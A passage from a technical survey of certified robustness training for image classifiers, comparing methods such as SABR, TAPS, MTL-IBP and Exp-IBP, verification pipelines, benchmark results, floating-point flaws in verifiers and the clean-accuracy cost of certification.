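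Müller and colleagues also compared the SABR bound with the exact margin, which a mixed-integer solver can find for a small MNIST network. Over 100 images, the SABR bound was generally closer to the exact margin than either the IBP bound or the result of a strong PGD attack. However, it often missed the worst case, so it could not serve as a certificate. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they also multiplied the output interval of every unstable ReLU by 0.8, which took the result even further from a valid bound.

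### TAPS and STAPS

TAPS (2023) splits the network into two parts. IBP carries the input box through the first part to produce a box of hidden outputs, and an attack searches this box for the point that gives the highest loss in the second part. COLT is similar, but TAPS also connects the gradient of the attack to the gradient of the interval bounds. De Palma explains that this lets the attack's result change the weights in the first part.

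Dividing the two-unit network after its hidden layer would not help. The box for the hidden outputs goes from 0 to 2 in each direction, the attack finds the corner (2, 2), and the margin is −1.5, as with IBP. The method needs ReLUs in the second part. Suppose the margin were instead

2.5 − ReLU(h₁ − h₂) − ReLU(h₂ − h₁).

IBP allows both new units to reach 2 and again gives −1.5. But only one of them can be positive at a time, so the true smallest margin is 0.5, which an attack on the box finds.

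STAPS applies the same division to SABR's small box instead of the full one. The extra attack slows training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training took about 39 hours with STAPS and about 5 hours with the simpler methods below, although on different hardware.

### CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) presents these simpler methods. They run an attack and IBP separately on the full box and take a weighted average of the results, with the weight α on the bound held constant during training. Let m_adv be the margin at the attack point and m̲ the IBP bound, and let L_adv and L_IBP be the corresponding losses.

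- CC-IBP averages the margins. Its loss is the cross-entropy of (1 − α)·m_adv + α·m̲, computed for every wrong class.
- MTL-IBP averages the losses: (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_IBP.
- Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which gives L_adv^(1−α) · L_IBP^α.

On the two-unit network with α = 0.1, the margin in CC-IBP is 0.9 · 0.5 − 0.1 · 1.5 = 0.30. This equals SABR's bound with λ = 0.1, and the two agree at every setting on this network. MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.9 · 0.474 + 0.1 · 1.701 = 0.597. The next table also shows how one gradient step of size 0.5 changes t from its starting value of 1.

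| Loss | Value | t after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Attack loss | 0.474 | 1.00 |
| Exp-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.539 | 0.97 |
| CC-IBP, α = 0.1, and SABR, λ = 0.1 | 0.554 | 0.96 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.597 | 0.92 |
| IBP loss | 1.701 | 0.18 |

The same weight therefore has different effects in different losses. In MTL-IBP, the gradient on t is a tenth of what the full IBP loss would give. In CC-IBP, it is about half as large as in MTL-IBP, because the cross-entropy is flatter at a margin of 0.30 than at −1.5. On this network, any positive weight would eventually bring t to zero, but in a real network tightness trades off against accuracy, and α controls how much accuracy is lost.

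CC-IBP and MTL-IBP differ most on images that the network classifies correctly by a wide margin under attack. Suppose the margin under attack is 5 and the IBP lower bound on the margin is −5. With α = 0.1, CC-IBP combines these into a margin of 4, which gives a loss of only 0.02, so training does little to tighten the bound for this image. The MTL-IBP loss is 0.51, nearly all of it from the bound. De Palma and colleagues prove that the MTL-IBP loss is never below the CC-IBP or Exp-IBP loss at the same α.

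Gowal and colleagues had already averaged the IBP loss with the clean loss, and in 2021 Fan and Li used the MTL-IBP formula with α fixed at 0.5 as a baseline in a layer-by-layer training scheme. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that baseline reached 26.2% certified accuracy under IBP, while De Palma and colleagues reached 34.6% with the same α. They attribute the difference to the layer-by-layer scheme and to their own use of the initialisation and penalties of Shi and colleagues.

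### Expressive losses

De Palma and colleagues call a loss expressive if it has a parameter α between 0 and 1 that meets three conditions:

- At α = 0 it equals the attack loss, and at α = 1 it equals the certified loss.
- For every α in between, it lies between these two losses.
- It rises continuously as α increases.

CC-IBP meets the conditions because the attack point lies in the box, so the IBP bound cannot exceed the margin at that point. Moving weight from the margin to the bound therefore cannot lower the loss. The same ordering makes MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP expressive. SABR also meets the conditions, with λ as the parameter, because its small box for a given λ contains those for all lower values. In the two-unit example, the box for λ = 0.1 lies inside the one for λ = 0.5.

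IBP-R is not expressive, since no weight on the area penalty turns its loss into the IBP loss. At one extreme, the mixture of Gowal and colleagues gives the clean loss instead of the attack loss. In COLT and TAPS, the attack can only move by whole layers, so the loss cannot be adjusted continuously. STAPS has SABR's λ, but because it divides the network at a fixed layer, λ = 1 gives the TAPS loss, not the IBP loss.

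Even the expressive losses do not always meet the definition in practice. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues computed the bounds at that radius but allowed attack perturbations of up to 4.2/255, as in IBP-R. The attack point can then lie outside the box used for the bounds, and its loss can exceed the IBP loss.

### How accuracy changes with the weight on the bound

Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at values of λ from 1 down to 0.0125 and tested them on 1,000 images with three verifiers: IBP, DeepPoly (a relaxed certifier closely related to CROWN) and their branch-and-bound program. At λ = 1, which is plain IBP training, all three certified nearly the same share of images. As λ fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, but IBP soon certified far fewer images, even though the training loss still contained IBP bounds. DeepPoly's certified accuracy fell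 more slowly. Certified accuracy under branch and bound rose at first because the network had become more accurate, and fell only when the bounds became too loose for the search. The pattern was stronger in a narrower network.

Similarly, in De Palma and colleagues' sweeps over α, clean accuracy falls steadily as α increases. Certified accuracy under IBP generally rises, although not for MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP at 8/255. Under tighter verifiers, it can rise and then fall.

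The choice of verifier matters most when the weight on the bound is small. The table gives the certified accuracies of CNN-7 networks trained with CC-IBP. Its middle column uses the better of the CROWN and IBP bounds.

| Dataset and radius | α | IBP | CROWN or IBP | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.1 | 94.30% | 96.37% | 98.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.00% | 52.37% | 63.78% |
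| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 34.02% | 34.02% | 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.05% | 23.58% | 26.39% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.05 | 0.92% | 10.64% | 11.87% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP certifies no images, but branch and bound certifies 64%. The IBP term made the network easier for other verifiers to certify long before IBP itself could succeed. At 8/255, branch and bound is less effective, so training has to tighten the bounds further. With α = 0.5, even IBP certifies nearly every image that branch and bound can.

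De Palma and colleagues chose the weights in this table by looking at accuracy on the evaluation images, a common practice in the field that can make results look slightly better than they are. They also ran a cleaner experiment in which they selected the weights on held-out training images. It compares two weights for the same loss on CIFAR-10, with branch and bound as the verifier:

| Radius and loss | Weight on the bound | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
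|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, CC-IBP | 0.01 / 0.003 | 79.95% / 81.93% | 63.70% / 61.12% |
| 2/255, MTL-IBP | 0.007 / 0.003 | 79.26% / 79.86% | 63.33% / 62.43% |
| 2/255, SABR | 0.01 / 0.003 | 79.69% / 81.48% | 63.33% / 60.01% |
| 8/255, CC-IBP | 0.7 / 0.5 | 51.45% / 53.62% | 35.29% / 35.11% |
| 8/255, SABR | 0.7 / 0.4 | 51.95% / 57.23% | 35.01% / 33.47% |

In all five rows, a smaller weight raises clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy, but the trade-off varies widely. At 2/255, CC-IBP gains two points of clean accuracy and loses 2.6 points of certified accuracy, while at 8/255, SABR gains more than five points of clean accuracy and loses 1.5 points of certified accuracy.

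Branch and bound still certifies 60% of the images at 2/255 when the bound's weight in the loss is only 0.003. Certified accuracy is only 1.2% for De Palma's adversarially trained network, which has no bound in its loss, so accuracy must collapse at some weight below 0.003. With IBP as the verifier, it has already collapsed at 0.01.

At 2/255, the useful values of α are around 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and in a narrow band around 0.1 for Exp-IBP, which is extremely sensitive to α. This order matches the two-unit example, where the same α had the strongest effect in MTL-IBP and the weakest in Exp-IBP. At 8/255, an α of about 0.5 works best for all three.

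A poorly chosen weight can lower both clean and certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, Müller and colleagues trained SABR with λ = 0.4 and reached 28.85% clean and 20.46% certified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues retrained it with λ = 0.01 and fifty times as much l1 regularisation, and reached 38.68% and 25.85%. Because they changed both settings, the gain cannot be attributed to λ alone.

### Whether the loss should match the worst case

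For any image, some value of α makes an expressive loss equal to the true worst-case loss. It seems natural to choose the α that brings the two losses closest on average, and the SABR and STAPS papers attribute their results to better approximations of the worst-case loss.

De Palma and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR on 80% of the training images, using five values of α at each radius. Since nobody can compute the true worst-case loss of CNN-7, they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on every margin of 100 held-out images and used the loss at the resulting bounds. They then selected α in two ways, by how closely the training loss matched this branch-and-bound loss and by the lowest sum of the clean loss and the branch-and-bound loss.

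The two criteria agreed only for MTL-IBP at 8/255, and the table above shows the five cases where they disagreed. At 2/255, the closest match was at the smaller weight, and the second criterion selected a loss that overstated the worst case. At 8/255, the closest match was at the larger weight, and the second criterion selected a loss that understated the worst case. In all five cases, the second criterion gave a higher sum of clean and certified accuracy on the test set, by 0.3 to 1.5 points at 2/255 and by 2.0 to 3.7 points at 8/255.

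Some of the differences at 2/255 could be chance, because they are small and the table reports only one network per setting. At 8/255 the closest match gave slightly higher certified accuracy, and it had a lower sum only because clean accuracy counts equally. Still, the experiment gives no reason to choose α by how well the loss approximates the worst case. It is more practical to train with several values and measure both accuracies on held-out images, using the verifier intended for the finished network.

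The same experiment weakens the original explanation of SABR. For the 2/255 target, De Palma and colleagues ran SABR with a training radius of 4.2/255, so the small box could lie well outside the region to be certified. SABR still reached 79.69% clean and 63.33% certified accuracy, up from 79.24% and 62.84% in the original experiments. The small box therefore does not need to contain the worst permitted input. De Palma and colleagues conclude that being able to adjust the balance between attack and bound matters more than how a particular loss combines them.

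### How strong the attack has to be

The attack takes up much of the training time, so it is useful to know how weak it can be. De Palma and colleagues trained networks with CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 using eight attack steps, a single step from a random starting point, and no attack. In the last case, they used the unperturbed image in place of the attack point and raised α to make up for some of the lost certifiability.

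| Attack in the loss | 2/255, clean / certified | 8/255, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.12% / 38.80% | 57.95% / 33.21% |
| One step | 80.22% / 62.94% | 53.71% / 35.27% |
| Eight steps | 80.09% / 63.78% | 53.12% / 35.17% |

At 2/255, leaving out the attack reduces certified accuracy by 24 points, much as it did when SABR's small box was centred on the unperturbed image. At 8/255 the drop is only two points, probably because the bound already has half the weight. A single attack step is nearly as good as eight at 2/255 and slightly better at 8/255. Using one step also cuts the training time at 2/255 from about five hours to three.

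This is surprising because single-step adversarial training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but loses almost all resistance to attacks with more steps. De Palma and colleagues suspected that the IBP term prevents this overfitting, but had not checked whether the same networks would overfit without the term.

In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) made the comparison on a deeper, 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. When training with the simplest one-step attack at 8/255, accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly fell to almost zero about halfway through. Adding the IBP term through either MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP prevented the fall, but Exp-IBP did so only at settings that made the IBP loss extremely small, which reduced accuracy under attack.

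### Where the choice of loss matters

On CNN-7, with a slow ramp-up and the initialisation of Shi and colleagues, the expressive losses behave alike. They behaved differently in a setting tested on the 18-layer network, where the schedule was short and had no ramp-up, so the IBP loss was enormous at the start. With both losses tuned for certified accuracy under IBP at 8/255, MTL-IBP reached almost zero and Exp-IBP nearly 20%.

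For example, suppose the attack loss is 2 and the IBP loss is 1,000,000. With α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss is about 100,000, and training becomes unstable. Lowering α to 0.000001 reduces the loss to 3, but once the IBP loss has fallen to 10, the bound contributes only 0.00001 and no longer influences the weights. With α = 0.1, the Exp-IBP loss starts at 7.4 and is 2.3 when the IBP loss reaches 10. Each tenfold reduction in the IBP loss lowers the Exp-IBP loss by a fifth, so the bound influences the weights throughout training. Exp-IBP is therefore worth trying on a deep network when the usual measures against wide intervals are not available. On CNN-7, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP are easier to tune.

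## Certifying the trained network and comparing results

A training loss does not have to be a valid bound, so the certificates must come from running a verifier on the trained network, one test image at a time.

### The order of the checks

Each image goes through a series of checks, cheapest first, and leaves the series as soon as one of them settles it.

1. Run the network on the unperturbed image. If the answer is wrong, the image counts as an error.
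2. Attack the image, usually with PGD. If the attack succeeds, no proof can exist and the image counts as not robust.
3. Compute the IBP bounds on the margins. If all are positive, the image is certified.
4. Do the same with CROWN-IBP or CROWN.
5. Run branch and bound up to a time limit. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or a time-out, and a time-out counts as not certified.

The order of the verifiers affects only the computing time. They are all sound, so a proof from any one of them certifies an image even if the others fail. IBP is worth running even when a tighter method follows, because CROWN can fail on an image that IBP certifies. The attack runs before branch and bound, which might otherwise use its entire time limit on an image that is not robust.

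Mao and colleagues follow this scheme in their library *CTBENCH*, using IBP, CROWN-IBP and the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues use α,β-CROWN with the same limit. The choice between such verifiers seems to matter little. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MN-BaB and the verifier OVAL certified the same 6,436 images, and their results differed on only 15 others.

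### What each stage adds

Mao and colleagues used each verifier to measure the certified accuracy of CNN-7 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Each column of the table is one network, named after its training method. The last row accounts for the counterexamples that branch and bound found.

| | IBP | CROWN-IBP | TAPS | SABR | STAPS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 67.49% | 67.60% | 74.44% | 77.86% | 77.05% | 78.82% |
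| Certified with IBP | 54.22% | 49.92% | 28.22% | 12.12% | 0.72% | 0.62% |
| Certified with CROWN-IBP | 54.57% | 54.86% | 50.14% | 44.79% | 30.92% | 23.31% |
| Certified with branch and bound | 55.99% | 57.11% | 61.27% | 63.61% | 64.21% | 64.41% |
| Empirical robust accuracy | 56.10% | 57.28% | 62.62% | 65.56% | 66.09% | 67.69% |

On the network trained with pure IBP, the verifier that needs the least compute certifies nearly all of the images that can be certified. Branch and bound adds less than two percentage points, and only 11 images remain undecided.

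On the MTL-IBP network, IBP certifies 62 of 10,000 images. CROWN-IBP raises the total to 2,331, and branch and bound raises it to 6,441, leaving 328 undecided. Someone who can run only IBP at certification time is therefore better off with the IBP-trained network, even though the MTL-IBP network is better on both measures after the full procedure.

Full CROWN, which also tightens the intervals of the hidden units, can make much of the branch and bound unnecessary. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained MTL-IBP with De Palma and colleagues' published settings, CROWN certified 50.09% of the images.

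Certification can take much longer than training. On one GPU, Mao and colleagues trained the IBP network in about 3 hours and certified it in 36. They trained the MTL-IBP network in 10 hours and certified it in 75.

### When a certificate is wrong

Many verifiers ignore rounding in the network's arithmetic. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so subtracting 2²⁴ from the result gives 0 instead of 1. If the smallest margin is tiny, rounding can change its sign.

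*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows why floating-point error matters in certification. Jia and Rinard trained networks with PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then used a three-step method to construct images for which MIPVerify, the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, issued false certificates.

- Darken a certified image until the verifier only just certifies it. Multiplying the brightness by a factor smaller by another 10⁻⁷ would make the proof fail.
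- Use the verifier to find the image in the box with the smallest margin, which is barely above zero.
- Add random changes of at most 2·10⁻⁷ to small patches of that image. They hardly affect the true margin, but they alter the rounding errors, and after enough attempts the network may misclassify the image.

Jia and Rinard found such pairs of images for five ways of computing convolutions in the PyTorch library, on CPUs and GPUs. An ordinary test image is at much less risk, because its margin is usually far larger than the rounding error. But an attacker who can choose the inputs can look for images close to the limit. Jia and Rinard proved that such images exist for any continuous network that is robust at some image of a class and does not assign that class to every input.

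Requiring the bound to exceed a small threshold instead of zero would exclude the easiest cases, but Jia and Rinard warn that adjusting parameters does not solve the problem. A guarantee has to include bounds on the rounding errors of both the verifier and the network, unless the network is quantised to avoid floating-point numbers. Jia and Rinard also note that Reluplex and MIPVerify have occasionally given wrong results on large benchmarks that were not designed to cause errors.

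*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses sums to show that careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't remove the problem. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 before subtracting 2⁵³, and 1 if it adds the 1 last. Interval arithmetic that adds the 1 last returns exactly 1, the correct sum, but a program that adds it first still outputs 0. A GPU may change the order from one run to the next.

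Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their answers accordingly. The networks behave well in theory, but they misled every verifier tested. This attack requires a malicious supplier, so it matters most to people certifying networks from outside sources. People who certify their own networks mainly face problems from rounding near the limit and faulty software.

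A simpler mistake is to certify the wrong box. Programs often normalise images by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, and the radius ε must then be divided by the same standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the program leaves ε unchanged, the box is only a quarter as wide as intended. Attacking the certified images with separate code that applies the perturbation before normalisation can expose such mistakes. If any attack succeeds, there is an error somewhere, but there may still be one if every attack fails.

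### What a valid certificate leaves out

A certificate shows that the answer stays the same throughout the box, but not that the answer is right. We can check this against the labels on a test set, but in use there are no labels. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that always predicts the same class, so that every input gets a certificate even though the certificates are useless.

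An image may have a certificate even though someone has already tampered with it. If the attacker changed each colour value by at most ε, the original image lies in the box of radius ε around the received one, and a certificate for that box shows that the network gives both images the same answer. But if the attacker changed colour values by 6/255 and the certificate covers only 2/255, the received image may lie well inside the region of a wrong class and still have a valid certificate.

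The shape of the box also limits what a certificate covers. A certificate for 2/255 does not cover a change of 3/255 to a single colour value, even though nobody would notice it. It usually does not cover small rotations and shifts either.

Certified training may still help with some changes outside the box. Mao and colleagues tested their networks on MNIST-C, a version of MNIST with 15 kinds of corruption. Certified training preserved accuracy better than ordinary training under many of them, but not under changes in brightness. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, it helped against blur, noise and pixelation, but did worse under changes in brightness and contrast. A change in brightness shifts every pixel in the same direction, often by much more than the certified radius.

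Cullen and colleagues add that certificates for single inputs do not protect against an attacker who corrupts the training data or steals the model. Certificates can even help an attacker search for adversarial examples by showing which regions contain none. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other precautions. They call for studies of how users understand such claims. In the meantime, developers can at least state the radius, the type of perturbation and the arithmetic that a certificate assumes.

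### Testing the methods under equal conditions

Papers that introduce a certified training method usually include a table in which it beats older ones. According to Mao and colleagues, many papers copied the older results from earlier publications, although the training schedules, verifiers and time limits differed. Some published results were also the best of three runs.

*CTBENCH* retrained CNN-7 with six certified training methods. It used the same schedules, verifiers and fixed random seed for all six, along with the initialisation and penalties of Shi and colleagues, but tuned each method's settings separately. The table compares the published certified accuracies with the new ones.

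| Method (published / retrained) | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 97.95% / 98.26% | 93.10% / 93.80% | 52.85% / 55.99% | 34.97% / 35.28% | 17.87% / 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.76% / 98.21% | 92.98% / 93.90% | 53.97% / 57.11% | 33.38% / 32.59% | 17.93% / 22.14% |
| SABR | 98.22% / 98.40% | 93.40% / 93.68% | 62.84% / 63.61% | 35.13% / 35.34% | 20.46% / 20.96% |
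| TAPS | 98.39% / 98.52% | 93.62% / 93.95% | 61.56% / 61.27% | 35.10% / 35.25% | 20.82% / 21.58% |
| STAPS | 98.37% / 98.47% | 93.51% / 93.64% | 62.98% / 64.21% | 34.65% / 35.11% | 22.16% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 98.38% / 98.37% | 93.62% / 93.90% | 63.24% / 64.41% | 35.44% / 35.41% | 26.09% / 27.73% |
| Lead of the best method over IBP, in points | 0.44 / 0.26 | 0.52 / 0.15 | 10.39 / 8.42 | 0.47 / 0.13 | 8.22 / 7.91 |

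At the large radii, the newer methods have almost no lead over IBP in certified accuracy. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP's certified error was 8.15% higher than the best method's in the published results, but only 2.48% higher after retraining. Over three random seeds, certified accuracy averages 93.82% for IBP and 93.90% for TAPS, with standard deviations of about 0.1, so the remaining difference could be due to chance. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, the newer methods lead by 8 points, far more than the variation between seeds.

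The older methods improved because of both corrected code and better settings, and Mao and colleagues say that nobody can fully separate the two effects. They came close for IBP on MNIST at 0.3. With the published settings, their code gave 93.18%, compared with the published 93.10%, and tuning raised this to 93.80%.

However, they did not tune every method equally thoroughly. For SABR, they mostly kept the published size of the small box, which was λ = 0.4 on TinyImageNet. De Palma and colleagues had already done about five points better on that dataset with a much smaller box and stronger l1 regularisation.

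The comparison also prioritizes certified accuracy, which hides an important difference at 8/255. MTL-IBP and IBP have almost the same certified accuracy, but the MTL-IBP network has a clean accuracy of 54.28%, compared with 48.51% for the IBP network.

### Comparing whole fronts

Two networks are hard to rank if one has higher clean accuracy and the other has higher certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare sets of networks. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The networks that no other network dominates form a method's Pareto front. One method is clearly better than another only where its front lies above the other's.

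To find the fronts, they use an optimiser to tune all the training settings together, including the learning rate, the ramp-up length, the training radius and each method's own weights. The optimiser fits a statistical model to the results so far, then tries the settings that the model predicts will most enlarge the area under the front. Each method gets 300 trials on each benchmark, in three runs of 100.

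Running branch and bound on every trial would take too long, so the optimiser uses the share of images that IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN certifies. Only networks on the resulting front go to α,β-CROWN. This shortcut works better at large radii. Among the MTL-IBP finalists on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between certified accuracy with CROWN and with branch and bound was 0.98 at 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255. The search may therefore have discarded some good MTL-IBP networks at the smaller radius.

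The next table gives the two ends of each front, as clean / certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | Method | Network with the highest clean accuracy | Network with the highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26% / 54.29% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49% / 54.13% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| | SABR | 83.10% / 60.03% | 79.90% / 64.49% |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54% / 62.82% | 79.10% / 64.61% |
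| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20% / 28.33% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43% / 28.72% | 49.73% / 34.78% |
| | SABR | 59.12% / 28.68% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82% / 32.55% | 51.87% / 35.74% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24% / 20.79% | 31.92% / 21.82% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38% / 20.71% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| | SABR | 42.27% / 23.13% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80% / 30.45% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

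Kaulen and colleagues conclude that, at the small radii, SABR is better for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. The TinyImageNet results support both conclusions, with each method ahead by about two points on its measure. On CIFAR-10, the evidence for SABR is good. One of its networks in the middle of the front reaches 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, compared with 81.54% and 62.82% for MTL-IBP. At high certified accuracy, MTL-IBP's advantage is only 0.12 points.

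At 8/255, the highest certified accuracies of all four methods are within one percentage point of each other, and IBP, the oldest method, produced the network with the highest clean accuracy. IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP are also nearly equal on MNIST at 0.3, where Kaulen and colleagues suspect that training based on IBP has reached its limit.

Better tuning helped CROWN-IBP most on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. One network has the same certified accuracy as in *CTBENCH*, 57.11%, but its clean accuracy is 77.69% instead of 67.60%. Part of this gain may come from computing a separate bound for each class, since *CTBENCH* used loss fusion. On TinyImageNet, SABR's clean accuracy was about ten points higher than in *CTBENCH*, and its certified accuracy was about eight points higher.

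### The settings that mattered most

Kaulen and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in accuracy each setting explains. For SABR and MTL-IBP, the weight on the bound (λ or α) was among the most important settings in every case. The radii used for training and for the attack also often mattered a lot, although many papers use standard values for them.

Two SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, both with λ = 0.012, illustrate the effect of the training radius. The one trained at 1.14 times the target radius reached 83.10% clean and 60.03% certified accuracy, and the one trained at 1.55 times reached 81.96% and 64.11%. Other settings also differed, including the learning rate and the l1 regularisation, so the radius may not account for the whole difference.

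For IBP and CROWN-IBP, the weight κ on the clean loss was decisive. At the end of the ramp-up, the clean loss still had about 90% of the weight at 2/255 and 75% at 8/255 in the IBP networks with the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. This helps explain how IBP can reach such high clean accuracy at 8/255, since the losses of SABR and MTL-IBP contain no clean term.

The best final value of β in CROWN-IBP depends on the radius. For the CIFAR-10 networks on the front that Kaulen and colleagues list, β ended between 0.87 and 1 at 2/255, so training kept the tighter bound almost entirely. At 8/255 it was at most 0.06, so training ended on nearly pure IBP bounds. This agrees with Jovanović and colleagues' finding that training with tight bounds works poorly at large radii.

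A wider search range for λ and α might have improved the SABR or MTL-IBP front. The search allowed both parameters to vary only between 0.001 and 0.5, and several of the best networks use values at or very near these limits. On TinyImageNet, the networks at both ends of the MTL-IBP front have α = 0.001. At 8/255, the SABR network with the highest certified accuracy has λ = 0.5.

### Tuning on the test set, and chance

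Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is common, to make their results comparable with earlier ones. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, the fronts tuned on the test set dominated the new ones for every method, and at 8/255 they did so almost everywhere. They conclude that tuning on test images has substantially inflated published results. If the networks trained on only the remaining four fifths of the images, part of the drop would come from having less training data.

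Selecting the best of many runs also favours those that did well by chance. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their selected settings with three seeds, some networks no longer belonged on the front. The standard deviation was up to 0.5 points, and they treat only larger differences as significant, so MTL-IBP's lead of 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is not significant.

The test set also adds some uncertainty. A certified accuracy of 64% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Comparing two networks image by image is more precise, because they mostly succeed and fail on the same images. On the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255, all six of Mao and colleagues' certified networks succeeded on 4,311 images and all six failed on 2,350. If their failures were independent, the expected numbers would be 507 and 35.

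### How much computation a fair comparison needs

Verification can take more time than the search for good settings. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the 300 trials took 237 hours, but verifying the ten selected networks took about 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Most of that time went into images that hardly affect the ranking. Kaulen and colleagues obtained essentially the same front in 208 hours by lowering the limit to 100 seconds. For SABR, this change cut the time from 1,585 to 227 hours. On TinyImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds to preserve the fronts, which roughly halved the time.

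A shorter time limit is suitable for choosing between settings, but it lowers the certified accuracies somewhat, so the final figures need the longer limit. The shorter limit also makes a comparison unfair if the competing result was computed with ten times as long per image.

Reducing the number of trials does more harm. For SABR on TinyImageNet, the area under the front grew by 9% between the 50th and the 100th trial of each run. If a good configuration already exists, varying only the weight on the bound takes less compute than a full search. Kaulen and colleagues tried this for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, using 20 values of the weight α and taking the other settings from De Palma and colleagues. With CROWN as the verifier, the result was about as good as their full search at 8/255 and slightly worse at 2/255.

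*Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) provides the trained weights of 145 networks with their measured accuracies, so researchers can test a new method against these fronts without repeating the whole search. They can certify these networks with the same verifier and time limit as their own network instead of copying figures from a paper.

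## The cost in clean accuracy and how to reduce it

A certified network misclassifies more unperturbed images than an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. Melis and colleagues and De Palma compared the two kinds on the CNN-7 architecture, so the difference in clean accuracy shows how much is lost by making robustness provable, beyond the loss from robustness itself. Their certified networks were trained with two recent methods, AD-CERT and CC-Dist, both explained below. The losses are in percentage points.

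| Dataset and radius | Adversarial / AD-CERT | Loss | Adversarial / CC-Dist | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% / 99.25% | 0.2 | – | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% / 98.85% | 0.6 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% / 79.21% | 9.5 | 88.23% / 81.55% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% / 53.69% | 19.9 | 78.16% / 55.13% | 23.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% / 40.06% | 6.7 | 47.18% / 43.78% | 3.4 |
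| ImageNet64, 1/255 | – | – | 40.30% / 28.17% | 12.1 |

The drop in clean accuracy is negligible on MNIST. On ImageNet64 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, the certified network correctly classifies over 25% fewer clean images than its adversarially trained counterpart.

### Robustness and provability

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, so the total loss compared with ordinary training has two parts. In the small MNIST networks of Salman and colleagues, clean accuracy was 98.0% after ordinary training, 96.7% after PGD training at ε = 0.1 and 95.9% after Wong and Kolter's certified training at the same radius. Training for robustness therefore lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, and making the robustness provable lowered it by another 0.8.

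On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks that Melis and colleagues used lose 15 points of clean accuracy when the radius grows from 2/255 to 8/255, even though their training involves no certifier. Training networks to be provably robust lowers clean accuracy by a further 9.5 points at 2/255 and 19.9 points at 8/255.

The second figure depends on which adversarially trained network is the reference. Melis and colleagues took four such networks at 8/255, trained with PGD or a variant called EDAC, and trained an AD-CERT network from each.

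| Reference network | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Clean accuracy with AD-CERT | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 240 epochs | 78.71% | 35.93% | 53.17% | 25.5 |
| PGD, 30 epochs | 76.14% | 42.55% | 53.90% | 22.2 |
| EDAC, 240 epochs | 78.95% | 42.48% | 53.49% | 25.5 |
| EDAC, 30 epochs | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 19.9 |

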